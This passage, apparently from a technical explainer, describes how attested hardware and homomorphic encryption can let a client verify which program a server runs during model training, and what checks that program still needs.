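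### Using attested hardware

The server can also run the homomorphic program inside a trusted execution environment, so that the client can use remote attestation to check which program is running. On recent graphics cards, this protection slows ordinary training only modestly, even for models with about 40 billion weights, which are far larger than any of the proofs described above can handle. If the hardware's protection fails, for example because an attacker steals an attestation key, the attacker could run a different program unnoticed, but the data would still be homomorphically encrypted.

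Attestation identifies the program but not the data the server feeds into it. The program therefore has to check that it has received every ciphertext the hospital signed, or the server could still leave some out. In federated learning, the program also has to sign the finished model. Otherwise, the server could fine-tune the result after the updates had been added up correctly, as Zhu's server did.
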